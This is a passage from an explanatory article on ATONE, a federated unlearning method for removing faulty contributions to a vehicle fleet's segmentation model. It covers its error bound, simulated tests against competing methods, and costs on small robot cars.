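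A second theorem covers the case where training outside the subspace is not quite flat. If δ is the largest error in the estimated shrinkage per round, then the error of the subtraction is at most

(t − tᵤ) · δ · ‖gᵤ‖

where ‖gᵤ‖ is the length of the contribution's update. The error can therefore grow with every round that passes before removal.

In the two-parameter example, ‖gᵤ‖ is 5. Suppose training reduces the error in the second parameter by 2% per round, so δ is 0.02. After three rounds, 2.82 of the original 3 remains, and subtracting 3 overshoots by 0.18, within the limit of 0.3. After 50 rounds, only 1.09 remains, and subtracting 3 overshoots by 1.91, so the correction would do more harm than leaving the contribution in. The trial might reveal this, but the server would still have no accurate way to remove the contribution.

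### Tests with one faulty vehicle

Ding and colleagues simulated 50 vehicles driving through a city. A vehicle could take part in a round only when it was near a roadside unit. The vehicles' training images came from three real driving datasets: Foggy Cityscapes (street scenes with artificial fog added), ACDC (several kinds of bad weather) and BDD100K. A small network called LR-ASPP assigned each pixel to one of 19 classes. To create a fault, the researchers relabelled pedestrians as road in one vehicle's images during one period.

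They measured residual harm as the percentage of pedestrians that the model labelled as road, minus the same percentage for a model retrained without the fault, and averaged this difference over the rounds. They tested the three kinds of unlearning target on each of the three datasets, which gave nine settings.

In eight of the nine, ATONE left 43–61% less residual harm than FedEditor, the strongest competing method. This is impressive because FedEditor, like FedRecover and the method from *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024), was given the identity of the faulty contribution. Speed probably explains part of this result, since ATONE can begin suppressing a contribution before anyone confirms it is faulty. On Foggy Cityscapes, with individual examples as the target, ATONE brought the harm below 0.1 percentage points by round 47, four rounds before FedEditor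 and 25 before FLForensics.

The other two competitors, FLForensics and *FLTracer* (2023), had to find the faulty contribution themselves and then used FedRecover to remove it. They took 12.3 to 36.7 rounds after the first symptom to eliminate the harm, while ATONE took at most 5.7. ATONE also ranked the faulty contribution first 11.9 to 17.6 percentage points more often than FLForensics. However, the comparison puts FLForensics at a disadvantage because only one vehicle in 50 was faulty, a much smaller share than in its own tests.

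ATONE's mean intersection over union stayed within 0.36 points of the retrained model's. This accuracy measure compares the predicted and true areas of each class and averages over all 19 classes. A loss of almost 7 points in a single class would lower the average by only 0.36, so the figure doesn't rule out substantial damage to one rare class. The residual harm figure covers pedestrians mistaken for road but not, for example, cyclists.

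Suppression and subtraction were both necessary. Suppression alone left 1.43 to 2.37 points of harm outside the subspace, and subtraction alone left 1.16 to 1.93 points inside it. With both, the harm inside and the harm outside each stayed below 0.22 points. The harm that suppression left outside the subspace confirms that the part of a contribution the score ignores can do real damage. ATONE still found the faulty contribution in most settings, perhaps because symptoms appeared soon after the fault. Ding and colleagues don't state how many rounds passed between the fault and the symptoms.

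The symptoms were also easier to detect than they would be on the road. The researchers used half of the validation images as recent driving data and counted a symptom whenever the model labelled a marked pedestrian as road. A real car would not have these markings, and a fleet might report only a few near misses.

### Costs on robot cars

The researchers also ran ATONE on small MentorPi robot cars. The cars drove on an indoor track and trained on Foggy Cityscapes with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Removing a contribution with one of the two tracing methods took 2.7 to 7.3 times as long as with ATONE and required uploading 1.5 to 4.1 times as much data. The experiment shows that modest hardware can do the computation, but the near misses still came from the dataset rather than the robots' driving.

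The threshold κ determines how often the server runs a trial. Raising it cut uploaded data by a factor of up to 6.1, but ATONE then took up to 11.3 rounds to eliminate the harm. A carmaker might therefore set a low threshold for errors involving pedestrians and a higher one for less dangerous errors.

ATONE's scoring on the server took less than 6 milliseconds with up to 200 vehicles, and storage stayed at 206 megabytes, while FLTracer needed 63.5 seconds and 10.6 gigabytes. ATONE uses less storage because it doesn't keep old models and updates, but the server still has to keep eight numbers for each contribution, along with its sender and round.

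Secure aggregation would prevent the server from calculating those eight numbers, because it hides each vehicle's update. Each vehicle could send the numbers separately, which would reveal far less than the whole update. But the server would have to trust that they were correct, and a vehicle would have to reveal most of its old update if the server decided to remove that update.
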